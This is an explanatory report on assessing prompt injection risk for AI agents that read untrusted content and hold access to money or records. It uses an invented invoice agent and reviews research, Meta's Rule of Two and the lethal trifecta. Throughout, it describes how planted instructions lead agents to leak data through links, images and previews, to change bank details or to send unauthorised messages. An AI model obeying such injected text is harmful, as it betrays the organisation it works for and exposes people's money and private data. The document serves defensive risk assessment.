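# Deploying AI agents that read untrusted content and hold sensitive access: judging what risk is acceptable

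## Why an agent that reads untrusted content cannot be made fully safe

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to read mail, query a database or make a payment. Software acts on the agent's output, often with nobody watching each step, whereas a chatbot's text goes to a person who decides what to do with it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, describes the parts around the model: tools, outside data sources, memory, planning workflows, and the permissions that let the agent use them.

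Much of the work that organisations want to give agents arrives from outside, as mail, support tickets, invoices or web pages. All of this is untrusted content, meaning any text, image or file the agent receives that someone outside the organisation's control could have written or altered. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages as places where the company's browser agent may encounter hostile instructions. Recognising the sender gives little protection, because an attacker who takes over a supplier's mailbox can write from the supplier's address.

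In a prompt injection attack, an agent reads content containing planted instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the agent and leaves the instructions where the agent will read them. No known defense fully prevents this while keeping the agent useful, so anyone who approves an agent with access to money or private records accepts some risk of such an attack.

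### How an injection unfolds

The invoice agent, an invented example, works in the accounts department of a mid-sized company. It has tools to read the emails and attached invoices that suppliers send to a shared mailbox, and to look up the company's payment records, which show whom the company has paid, how much, and into which bank account. It also has tools to schedule payments and send replies, which both have effects outside the company. An employee has told it to process whatever came in overnight.

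An attacker emails an invoice that looks routine but also contains a passage written for the agent, perhaps in type too pale for a person to notice. When the agent calls its mail tool, the surrounding software adds the invoice's text to the model's input, after the company's standing instructions and the employee's request. The model produces its next output from the whole sequence. Most of the time, that output is the next ordinary step in handling an invoice. If the planted passage works, the model outputs a tool call that the attacker wanted, such as a reply containing the payment history or a payment to a new account. The software runs the call because the agent has permission to make it, so the attacker does not need to steal a password or exploit a bug in the ordinary sense.

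OpenAI's post describes a test in which an automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI had trained to find injections, planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

### Why the database fix does not carry over

Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem in SQL injection. A website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, and if the visitor typed a fragment of SQL, the database's command language, the database runs it. Parameterised queries fix this by giving the database a command with empty slots and having it treat whatever fills a slot as a value. A visitor can still type a command there, but the database will only store it or search for it.

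David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the NCSC's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous because it suggests a similar cure is coming. A database treats commands and values as different kinds of thing. A language model receives one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one, so it cannot guarantee that any text will be treated only as data. A developer can put the supplier's email between tags and add a sentence saying that everything inside them is data. The post recommends this, and it helps, but the tags and the sentence are also tokens, so they only change the probability of what the model produces next and cannot enforce the separation.

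The post says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, the security firm Gray Swan AI and several universities, makes the stronger conjecture that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data. Its evidence is that attackers have repeatedly got past such defences, first with image classifiers and then with language models.

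### The confused deputy

David C proposes a different comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program that holds privileges and is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 account of a mishap at a commercial timesharing company. Customers used a compiler that could write debugging output to any file they named. The company had also given the compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

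Hardy argues that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. He favours using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise their holder to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would pass it another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

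That repair works because the compiler's code writes statistics and debugging output in separate operations, and a programmer can attach the right authority to each. A language model has no such separation. It processes the employee's request and the supplier's invoice in one computation, so when it outputs a payment call, there is no reliable way to tell which of them produced it. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix the classical confused deputy, but David C argues that they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and limit the harm it does, and that the limits should come mainly from ordinary software that restricts what the agent can do, whatever the model outputs.

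The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance includes a scenario similar to the invoice agent's. A procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action they record.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

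Several papers from 2026 try to turn "probably never" into a theorem. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a standard model converts trusted and untrusted text into vectors in the same space. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of those vectors and has to guess which kind of text it came from, with both equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

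$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of vectors lie, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. Any overlap means some error. For single tokens the overlap is obvious, since the word "pay" gets the same vector in the company's instructions as in a supplier's email. Deeper in the network, where each vector also reflects its surroundings, the paper assumes the overlap and does not derive it. Training might shrink it a great deal.

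The property that the theorem rules out is also an odd measure of safety. It requires that two untrusted texts with the same meaning always lead to the same decisions about tools, refusals and memory, so a model that followed every injection, however the attacker phrased it, would satisfy it. Despite these objections, the theorem is still useful because it shows that training and filtering inside such a model come with no guarantee, though it doesn't show how often attacks succeed. Pant and colleagues exempt designs in which a separate program outside the model decides which tool calls to allow.

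Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a filter that rewrites input before the model receives it. If the filter leaves every safe input unchanged and gives nearly identical results for nearly identical inputs, it must also leave unchanged some inputs exactly on the border of the safe region, so it cannot make every output strictly safe. This result, too, does not rule out better training, different architectures or filters that sacrifice some usefulness.

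A third argument would hold even for a model that separated instructions from data perfectly. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The difficulty is the claim of approval, which may be true. For the invoice agent, the equivalent is a supplier's note saying that the finance manager agreed to the new bank details on Tuesday. Suppose the agent sees exactly the same thing whether the manager did agree or a thief wrote the note. It must then pay with the same probability, *p*, in both cases, so it pays the thief with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest supplier with probability 1 − *p*. Because these probabilities add up to 1, training cannot lower both.

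Only outside evidence can distinguish the two situations, such as a call to the supplier on a number already on file. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not show such pairs always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify. A change of bank details is an easy example to imagine, and human clerks face the same problem.

### The claim that a new model has solved it

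OpenAI conceded in a December 2025 post that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering. The concession is somewhat more credible because OpenAI has a browser agent to promote. In the same post, OpenAI said it expects the practical risk to keep falling.

Seven months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested otherwise. It relied on the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document in which the AI company Anthropic reports its own tests of the model. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 129 browser scenarios with safeguards off and in none with the strongest safeguards on. The same card reports that some attacks succeeded in coding and general computer use even with extra safeguards. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026), which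 is a much weaker claim than saying the problem is solved.

Schneier (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prevention is impossible in the general case but that blocking is getting much better in specific cases. The first reader to comment questioned whether we know that prevention is impossible, which is fair given how much the proofs assume. The two claims are compatible because we can't infer how often attacks succeed from the lack of a guarantee, and a clean run of tests covers only the attacks and settings tested. How well such a result applies to an accounts mailbox depends on who did the attacking, how many tries they had, and how closely the test resembled the deployment.

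### What full safety would cost

An agent is easy to make fully safe if it does not have to do anything. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, notes that a monitor that denies every tool call is trivially secure by the paper's criterion. But a useful agent can fail the classical standard of noninterference, which requires that nothing an outsider receives depend on the user's private data. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests fails this standard because its job is to tell outsiders when its user is free.

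Dongol gives a computer-checked proof of a more encouraging result between those extremes. Suppose a trusted planner fixes the agent's steps before it reads anything untrusted, and the software withdraws every tool an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted content. Then, under stated conditions, an injection reveals nothing that the same agent would not have revealed without it. However, this restriction prevents an agent from replying to an email after reading it. The proof also covers only leaks. It excludes attacks that make an agent act without disclosing anything, such as making the invoice agent pay the wrong account, and agents whose model chooses each step as it goes.

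The invoice agent shows how quickly restrictions can defeat an agent's purpose. Without supplier mail, it has nothing to process. If it loses the payment and reply tools once it has opened the first email, it can read invoices but not pay them. Removing its access to payment records would protect them from disclosure, but the agent could no longer detect that a supplier's bank account had changed since last month, which would make ordinary invoice fraud easier.

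David C's post describes a rule, taken from an online discussion, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose content it is processing. Under this rule, the agent could not schedule payments from the company's account while handling a supplier's invoice, because the supplier is not allowed to. The Record, a cyber security news site, reported that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents."

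No configuration is both fully safe and useful for the job, but many are partly safe and partly useful. For instance, the invoice agent could draft payments for an employee to release, which lowers the risk but saves less labour. Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" and Meta's "Rule of Two" both describe dangerous combinations of access, and can be used to decide what to give up.

### The vocabulary of risk

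Because the risk cannot be zero, somebody has to decide how much of it to accept, and security engineers already have terms for that decision. The risk assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is built on threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact. Here, the vulnerability is that the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

A threat is a person or event that could exploit a vulnerability and cause harm, such as a fraudster with an invoice template. Likelihood is the chance that this happens over a stated period, such as a year of supplier mail. Impact is the resulting damage, measured in money, exposed records or lost business. NIST defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk that remains after an organisation has applied its security measures, and *risk appetite* as the types and amount of risk that an organisation will broadly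 accept in pursuit of value. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by the risk owner, a named person with authority, to operate with a stated residual risk.

David C wants risk owners to understand that prompt injection remains a residual risk whatever product they buy, and adds that a system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model. For the invoice agent, the risk owner might be the finance director. The document they sign would have to state plainly that the agent may one day pay a fraudulent invoice or send a supplier's payment history to a stranger, and estimate how often this could happen and how large the losses could be.

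## Mapping what the agent can read, reach and change

To estimate how much harm an injection could do, the risk owner needs to know the agent's reach, meaning everything it can read, change or contact, directly or through the systems and credentials it touches. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) recommends recording, for every agent, which systems it logs in to and under whose identity, which data it can query or alter, which connectors it has, where it can send data, and how far it acts without approval. It also recommends assessing each product both as the vendor ships it and as the customer has configured it. The map should describe the configured version, because the customer decides which connectors to attach and which approvals to switch on. For the same reason, a vendor's feature list is a poor guide to an agent's reach.

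The mapper lists the agent's inputs and who can write to each, then the data, tools and credentials it has, and then the ways data can leave. Finally, the mapper traces each credential to everything it gives access to.

### Inputs, and who can write to them

An input is anything that ends up in the text or images the model processes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists web pages, emails, PDFs, support tickets and code repositories among the content that an outside attacker may control. So the mapper should ask, for each input, who could have written any part of it. People often name the department that owns the system instead, but that doesn't identify who could have written the content.

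A shared inbox is the simplest case. The accounts department owns it, but anyone who knows the address can write to it. Internal systems are easier to misjudge because they sit behind a company login, which makes them look trustworthy. A supplier's record is in the company's own database, but the supplier probably typed its trading name and contact details into a registration form, and the agent reads those fields too. A price list that suppliers update has the same problem, as does a wiki that contractors can edit.

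People mapping an agent's inputs also tend to leave out other agents. If a purchasing agent reads supplier websites and passes a summary to the invoice agent, the summary may carry an injection, so it counts as untrusted content. An agent with persistent memory can likewise carry an injection from one session to a later one.

Some text reaches the model without anyone requesting it. Mail and chat software often fetches a linked page to show a preview, and the page's title and description can end up in the model's input. Tool makers write descriptions that the model reads when it chooses a tool. Users also install skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular kind of task. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) analysed the source code of 11 agents and found 1,566 possible paths from the content of a skill file to operations that use the agent's powers. These paths were leads for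 later testing, so the count shows how much there is to check but is a poor guide to how many flaws exist.

### What the task uses and what the permissions allow

For each data store, tool and credential, the mapper should record both what the task uses and what the permissions allow. The permissions matter more, because an attacker can use an injection to request any call that the software will accept, not just the calls the task needs. A year of logs might show the invoice agent reading supplier records and never editing one. If its login also allows editing, those logs won't show that an attacker could use the agent to change the records. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that even without an attacker, a cooperative agent can go beyond its assignment when its credential lets it.

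Inherited logins widen this gap. According to Neelou and colleagues, coding agents, office copilots, browser agents and most chat assistants use the login of the person running them, while voice agents and business-process agents usually have their own accounts. An agent that uses a person's login gets every permission that person has accumulated, so the same agent can read, reach and change different things when a new clerk runs it than when the finance director does. Sharing a login also makes the audit log unreliable, because the log attributes everything the agent did to the employee.

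An agent that can search a collection of documents can read any file that the access settings expose by mistake. A salary file that all staff had permission to open may have caused no trouble for years because nobody knew where it was, but the agent's search will find it.

### Ways out, including the ones nobody lists

Data can leave through mail, chat messages and uploads, and less obviously through web requests, which people think of as reading. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a page also sends the site the full address requested, and that sites commonly log those addresses. If an attacker gets an agent to request an address with private data added to the end, whoever runs the site receives that data. A tool for fetching web pages therefore belongs on the map both as an input and as a way for data to leave.

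Loading an image makes the same kind of request. A chat window that displays an image from an outside address contacts that address without the user clicking anything. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recounts that the security blog's author reported this channel in early 2023 to OpenAI, and also to Microsoft, which generally stopped Bing Chat from loading images that May. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (Willison, 2023) notes that OpenAI had added a check on image addresses by December. Link previews can leak data too. The security firm PromptArmor warns that apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch a preview of any link in a message, so an agent that posts a link can leak data as soon as it replies.

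Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay measured how often a leak of this kind could happen without the user noticing in *Silent Egress* (2026). They built an agent on Qwen2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, and asked it only to summarise a web page. The surrounding software automatically fetched the page and put its contents into the model's input, which also held an invented secret. Instructions planted in the page told the agent to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled. The researchers tried four hiding places for the instructions (the page's title, description, body and link text), two ways of reaching the page (directly or through redirects), and two ways of sending the secret (whole or in four pieces). They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

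A request reached the server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%), and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's visible reply gave no sign of the leak, so checking replies alone would have missed nearly all of them. Splitting the secret, which is meant to defeat filters that look for a complete password, made the attack less reliable. Requests arrived in 185 of 240 runs with the secret split, against 238 of 240 when the attack tried to send it whole. The paper's figures for how well splitting hides a secret are doubtful, because it reports a leak within the first three requests in 16% of runs but within the first request in 26%, which is impossible under its own definition.

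The 88% is not a guide to how a current model would behave, because Lan and colleagues tested only one weak model, put the secret directly in front of it and gave it hardly any instructions. They suggest that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 5 suggest the opposite. The experiment does show that the channel works and is easy to miss. It also gives a reason to include the channel on the map even if the agent's instructions firmly warn against it. In a smaller comparison with 30 runs per defence, a warning never to follow web content cut successful leaks only from 100% to 67%, while software that refused any address outside an approved list stopped all of them.

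### Following each credential

A credential on the list usually gives access to something else that should be listed. For example, many services let users reset a password by email, so anyone who can read a mailbox can take over the accounts that rely on it for recovery. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, imagines an attacker writing to a personal assistant agent and asking it to forward its owner's password reset messages and then delete them. The list should therefore include those accounts and whatever they give access to.

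The mapper follows each branch until it reaches a system that gives no further access. Some branches will instead end at a supplier's or a bank's system that the company can't inspect. It is better to record those as unknown than to assume they give no further access.

### The map as a graph

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) borrows an older security method called source-sink analysis. An attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). The lists contain both, and a directed graph shows how they connect. Each listed item is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the first can put information into the second, open it or change it. An exposure is any path that starts at an input an outsider can write to, passes through the agent, and ends at a sensitive asset or a way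 out of the system.

The model can't reliably keep its inputs apart, so every input can affect every tool, and the map needs an arrow for each pair. The arrow belongs there even if the agent never copies text from that input into a tool call, because, as *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) argues, untrusted content also influences the agent's decisions, sometimes several steps or sessions later.

To find the exposures, the mapper marks every input that an outsider can write to, then follows the arrows from each marked point and marks whatever they lead to, until nothing new gets a mark. Any sensitive asset or way out that ends up marked is exposed, and the mapper can trace the route back by noting where each mark came from. This is a breadth-first search, which needs to look at each arrow only once, so a person can do it on paper for a small agent and a computer can do it almost instantly for a large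 one. One route is enough to establish an exposure, so the mapper doesn't need to list them all, which would be much harder because routes multiply wherever paths branch and rejoin. After any change, the mapper can run the search again to see whether another route remains.

The search also works backwards, from a dangerous action to whatever could lead to it. This is convenient when an agent has many inputs but only a few dangerous actions. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* found its paths this way, starting from sensitive function calls and tracing their callers.

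*X-AgentRed* (2026), a system that tests personal agents by attacking them, builds a similar graph out of tools. It draws an arrow from one tool to another if the first tool's effect could supply something the second needs, then joins the arrows into longer sequences. People can use the same method, since it is much easier to judge one arrow than to imagine a five-step attack. An arrow shows only that a connection is possible. An agent often shares a document with a colleague through the same path that could leak it to a stranger, so finding an exposure does not mean that the company should remove it.

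A path from an outsider's content to an outbound channel is enough to let the outsider send messages in the company's name. Stealing data also requires private data to reach the agent that reads the outsider's content, or another agent further along the path.

### The invoice agent's map

The table sets out the map for the invoice agent, which is an invented example, as are all the details here.

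| Item | What the task uses | What the permissions or settings allow | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox | Reading new supplier mail | Anyone can write to it, and the agent can read years of old mail | Supplier portals that send password resets to this address |
| Payment records | Checking a supplier's past payments | Reading every supplier's record and editing bank details | The weekly payment run, which takes bank details from the records |
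| Payment tool | Paying known suppliers | Paying any account, with a free-text reference | The payee, who receives the money and the reference |
| Reply tool | Answering the sender | Writing to any address | Anyone with an email address |
| Price lists in a shared folder | Checking an invoice's prices | Suppliers can edit the lists | The agent's input |
| Purchasing agent | Receiving order summaries | It reads suppliers' websites | The agent's input |
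| Accounts team's chat channel | Posting a daily summary | Posting any text, including links | Outside websites, through link previews |

Outsiders can write to the mailbox, the price lists and the suppliers' websites. The agent reads all three and can reach everything else in the table, so everything is exposed. Most people would first think of the two paths from a supplier's email to the payment tool and to the reply tool.

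The path through the payment records is easier to overlook. An injection could lead the agent to change a supplier's bank details, and the weekly payment run would then send the money to the attacker. A limit on the agent's payment tool would not prevent this, because the agent itself makes no payment. Nobody would find this path by studying the task, which never involves editing a record. It exists only because the administrator gave the agent a login that can edit as well as read.

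The chat channel could also leak data, even though the daily summary goes only to colleagues. If the chat app fetches link previews, a link in the summary could send supplier data to an outside server before anyone in accounts has read it. The payment reference can also carry text, but stealing a database that way would be slow and conspicuous.

### The lethal trifecta

A full map takes time, so a company with dozens of agents needs a way to decide which to map first. The best-known quick test, Willison's lethal trifecta, checks whether one agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. If an agent has all three, as the invoice agent does, an attacker who can get text in front of it may be able to make it collect the data and send it.

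Most of the wrong answers are about the third property, because a person who checks only for a mail tool will miss web requests, images and previews. Willison adds that when researchers report such an attack on a product, the vendor usually fixes it by blocking the route that let data out. A customer who combines tools from different makers gets no such fix, because no maker is responsible for the combination. Many people now combine tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

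The AI Risk Quadrant gives some idea of how common the trifecta is. Three employees of Adversa AI, a security vendor, wrote it, according to the company's *Authors & Contributors*, so they have a commercial interest in agents looking dangerous. They chose 100 well-known agents for coverage and market relevance and scored each one in its documented default configuration, using vendors' documents, published vulnerabilities and other people's research. Adversa AI describes the exercise as "not a penetration test or hands-on security audit", although SecurityWeek covered it under the title *Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked*.

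Neelou and colleagues found the trifecta in 98 of the 100 agents. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* defines it much as Willison does, and counts any default channel that can send data outside the operator's control. The figure is believable, since products with none of these channels would be of little use as agents, but it describes popular products as shipped, not as a particular company has set them up. The report also claims that one hostile document can compromise almost any agent in production, which doesn't follow from the figure. The trifecta means that an attack path exists, but the review ran no attacks, so it can't show how often an injection would succeed.

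Only 11 of the agents counted as both capable and well defended. That count partly reflects how much vendors publish, because the scoring rules cap the credit for a defence without public evidence. The project's lead, Eugene Neelou, confirmed to Help Net Security, in *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), that "independent verification" means evidence from public sources. So some of the 83% of claimed defences that lack verification may still work. The project also found that the ability to execute tools explains 76% of the variation in potential damage, but this partly follows from the scoring method, since the damage score itself counts code execution, file access and network access.

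### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens it to cover harmful actions too. Meta borrowed the name from an older rule for the Chromium browser and drew on Willison's trifecta for the idea. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, the rule allows an agent no more than two of these properties within a session:

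- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file, a database entry or a bank balance. Meta requires supervision if a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot start a new session with an empty context window (the text the model works from). The supervision can be a person who approves actions or "another reliable means of validation".

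Meta gives an example for each permitted pair.

| Pair | Meta's example | How Meta restricts the remaining property |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and holds a user's private details | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent opens only addresses that trusted sources have returned |
| A and C | A research assistant that browses and fills in forms on any website | The browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins, and the agent gets little private information beyond the request |
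| B and C | An internal coding agent that can change production systems | Software filters data according to who wrote it, and people review what it wrongly blocks |

In all three examples, the agent keeps a restricted form of the property it is said to lack. The travel assistant still makes bookings, so its safety depends on a person reading each confirmation carefully. The coding agent still reads data, and its safety depends on the filter correctly identifying who wrote it. For an email agent, Meta suggests accepting mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. This would protect the invoice agent poorly, because a fraudster may be writing from a supplier's real mailbox.

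Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it counts changes of state, and so covers harms that the trifecta misses. Suppose the invoice agent could read invoices and schedule payments but could not see past records or send messages. Leaving aside the payment reference, it would pass the trifecta test, because it would have no private data to steal and no way to send any, yet it could still pay a thief. It would fail the Rule of Two, since the payment system is sensitive and a payment changes state.

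Willison then updated the *New prompt injection papers* post to point out a gap. Meta's diagram had labelled the overlap of A and C "safe", but an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to anything private. Willison reports that Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk" on all the overlaps. The change matters for anyone who treats meeting the rule as sufficient, because an agent with two properties avoids the worst combination but may still need a full map of what it can read, reach and change.

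An agent can also switch pairs during a session. Meta's example begins with A and C, browsing the internet, and then makes a one-way switch to B by disabling communication before the agent opens internal systems. The web text is still in the context after the switch, so the agent now has A and B. If communication were turned back on, an instruction picked up on the web could make the agent send out what it had since read. Meta doesn't detail how to make the switch safely, but its principle for judging one is that no attack should be able to complete the whole chain from A through B to C. The invoice agent can't switch this way because it needs the supplier's email, the payment records and the payment tool for the same invoice, so under the rule it needs supervision.

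Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address an agent's ordinary mistakes, excessive privileges, or milder results of injection such as false information in a reply. It also says a design that follows the rule can still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle of granting only the access a task needs. It concedes that the rule suits some useful agents poorly, such as background processes that would be pointless if they had to wait for a person.

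### When the agents pass and the team fails

The rule has a loophole when it is applied to one agent at a time, which Meta's post does not discuss. Suppose the company splits the invoice agent in two. The first agent reads supplier mail and writes a summary. The second reads the summary, looks up the records and schedules payments. The first has only property A, and the second seems to have only B and C. But if the summary includes what the supplier wrote, it can carry an injection to the second agent.

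*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), named after an operating-system kernel, tests for this with a graph of the whole team, and its example happens to be a team of accounts-payable agents. The method labels each tool function as returning untrusted input (U), returning private data (P), or changing state or sending something out (C), and then follows the text that passes between agents. If R(U) is the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, and R(P) the set that private data can reach, the team breaks the rule when

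$$R(U) \cap R(P) \cap C \neq \varnothing$$

where C here is the set of agents that hold a C function. In other words, at least one agent that can act is within reach of both untrusted text and private data. The accounts-payable team failed this test. The paper's repaired version passed, because no model in it reads anything that a sender wrote beyond a few parsed fields. That keeps injected instructions out, but a parsed field can still contain a thief's account number.

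### What audit tools can find

Software can do part of the mapping. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that checks an agent's Python code and settings without running the agent. It looks for tools that pass outside input to a dangerous operation, passwords and keys left in files, and connection settings that grant too much access, such as letting an MCP server (a program that offers tools to the agent) reach a whole file system. On 22 samples containing 42 known flaws, it found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners raised no false alarms, but Semgrep found only 10 of the flaws and Bandit 11.

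Zhang and colleagues built the test set themselves, so the results probably overstate how well their tool works. The scanner also follows data only within a single function, so it can miss paths that cross functions, and it checks other programming languages only superficially. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), a later paper, examines context more closely. It observes that the same command-running operation can be harmless in one tool and dangerous in another, depending on what feeds it and what surrounds it. Its tool, AgentSecGraph, builds a graph around each sensitive operation, and the paper provides a collection of 67 real agent projects for studying such tools.

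*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the agent. The system, from Google and Michigan State University, first lists the agent's tools and outside sources. It then writes ordinary-looking requests aimed at each source, such as checking the unread mail, and examines the agent's steps for signs that a planted instruction has reached the agent. It revises the requests over ten rounds, temporarily blocking whatever it has found so that it keeps looking elsewhere.

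The researchers tested PI-Hunter on simulated workplaces in which some sources contained injections. Against an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the strongest attack, it identified 83% of the compromised sources in one benchmark, while an automated tester without this structure identified 26%. With the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, PI-Hunter identified only 48% and the other tester 35%. When a filter called PIGuard protected the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, PI-Hunter found 30%, partly because the filter was blocking some of the attacks. When PI-Hunter used broad requests instead of separate ones for each source, it found only 19% of the compromised sources on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a good argument for listing inputs one by one even when a person does the testing.

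He and colleagues have not yet tried PI-Hunter on live deployments. It also looks only for injections that are already there, while the map has to include every place where one could arrive. If PI-Hunter found nothing in the invoice agent's mailbox today, the arrow from the mailbox to the agent would stay on the map, because a stranger could send an injection tomorrow. Neither kind of tool could discover that suppliers can edit the price lists unless someone in the accounts department had told the mapper.

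## Working out what an attacker could do with the agent

A map shows what an injection could reach, but the harm also depends on how much control the attacker would gain over the agent. David C recommends assuming complete control and judging an injection's impact by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. In the invented invoice agent example, the risk owner would ask what a thief could do with a login that can read the supplier mailbox, edit payment records, pay any account and write to anyone.

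### Why the rule assumes the worst

Although a well-trained model ignores many injections, assuming that one will succeed avoids relying on the model's judgement, which the attacker is trying to corrupt and which may change whenever the vendor releases a new version. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, compares this approach to a change about a decade ago, when security teams stopped trying to block every piece of malware and began planning for machines that were already infected.

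The rule also keeps impact separate from likelihood. Otherwise, the model's refusals could be counted twice. For example, the finance director might halve the estimated loss from a fraudulent payment because the model usually refuses to pay strangers, then multiply the result by a low attack success rate from tests of the same model, which already reflects those refusals.

The rule overstates the harm in some cases. A thief with a stolen login sees the result of each action and can adjust, while someone who plants an injection usually has to write it before seeing anything. If an agent can read private records but has no way to send anything out, a thief with its login could copy the records, but an attacker using an injection could not. The attacker may also get less data than the permissions allow, because an agent can only leak what it has loaded. Limits like these can reduce the impact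 estimate if they hold regardless of what the model outputs. The model's refusals belong in the likelihood estimate instead.

Taken literally, the rule also gives a single loss figure, which is close to ruinous for an agent with broad access. A risk owner can't use that figure to compare two agents or to see whether removing a permission helped. Listing several outcomes, including the worst, and estimating the loss from each is more useful.

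### From a path to an outcome

Each exposed path on the map ends in a permission, and the permission determines what kind of harm is possible.

| Outcome | What the agent must be able to do | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaked | Read private data and send something outside | Emailing the payment history to a stranger |
| Records changed | Edit or delete stored information | Replacing a supplier's bank details |
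| Money moved | Pay, refund or order | Paying a false invoice |
| Service stopped | Delete, lock or overload something that others need | Deleting unread invoices from the mailbox |
| Foothold gained | Run code, obtain a credential, or change what another system relies on | Resetting the password to a supplier's portal |

For each path, the risk owner considers the largest action the software would accept. If the payment tool has no upper limit, a theft could exceed the company's usual invoice size, although a thief may stay within it to avoid attention. The risk owner then asks what the attacker could do next, since changed bank details cost the company nothing until the weekly payment run uses them. If two paths lead to the same loss, the company should count it once.

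A foothold is the hardest outcome to estimate because the harm depends on the system the attacker reaches next. The risk owner has to repeat the exercise for that system, using whatever access the attacker would have gained.

### What attackers and researchers have reached so far

Published cases are useful for checking these estimates, but many are demonstrations in which nobody lost anything. McKerchar notes that this is true of the most widely cited examples.

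EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files, internal sites and Teams chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs found it. An outsider could email an employee, and when the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve the email and send private data to the outsider's server without the employee clicking anything. The attack could leak whatever Copilot had loaded for the conversation, including retrieved files and the chat history, but not all of the company's stored data at once.

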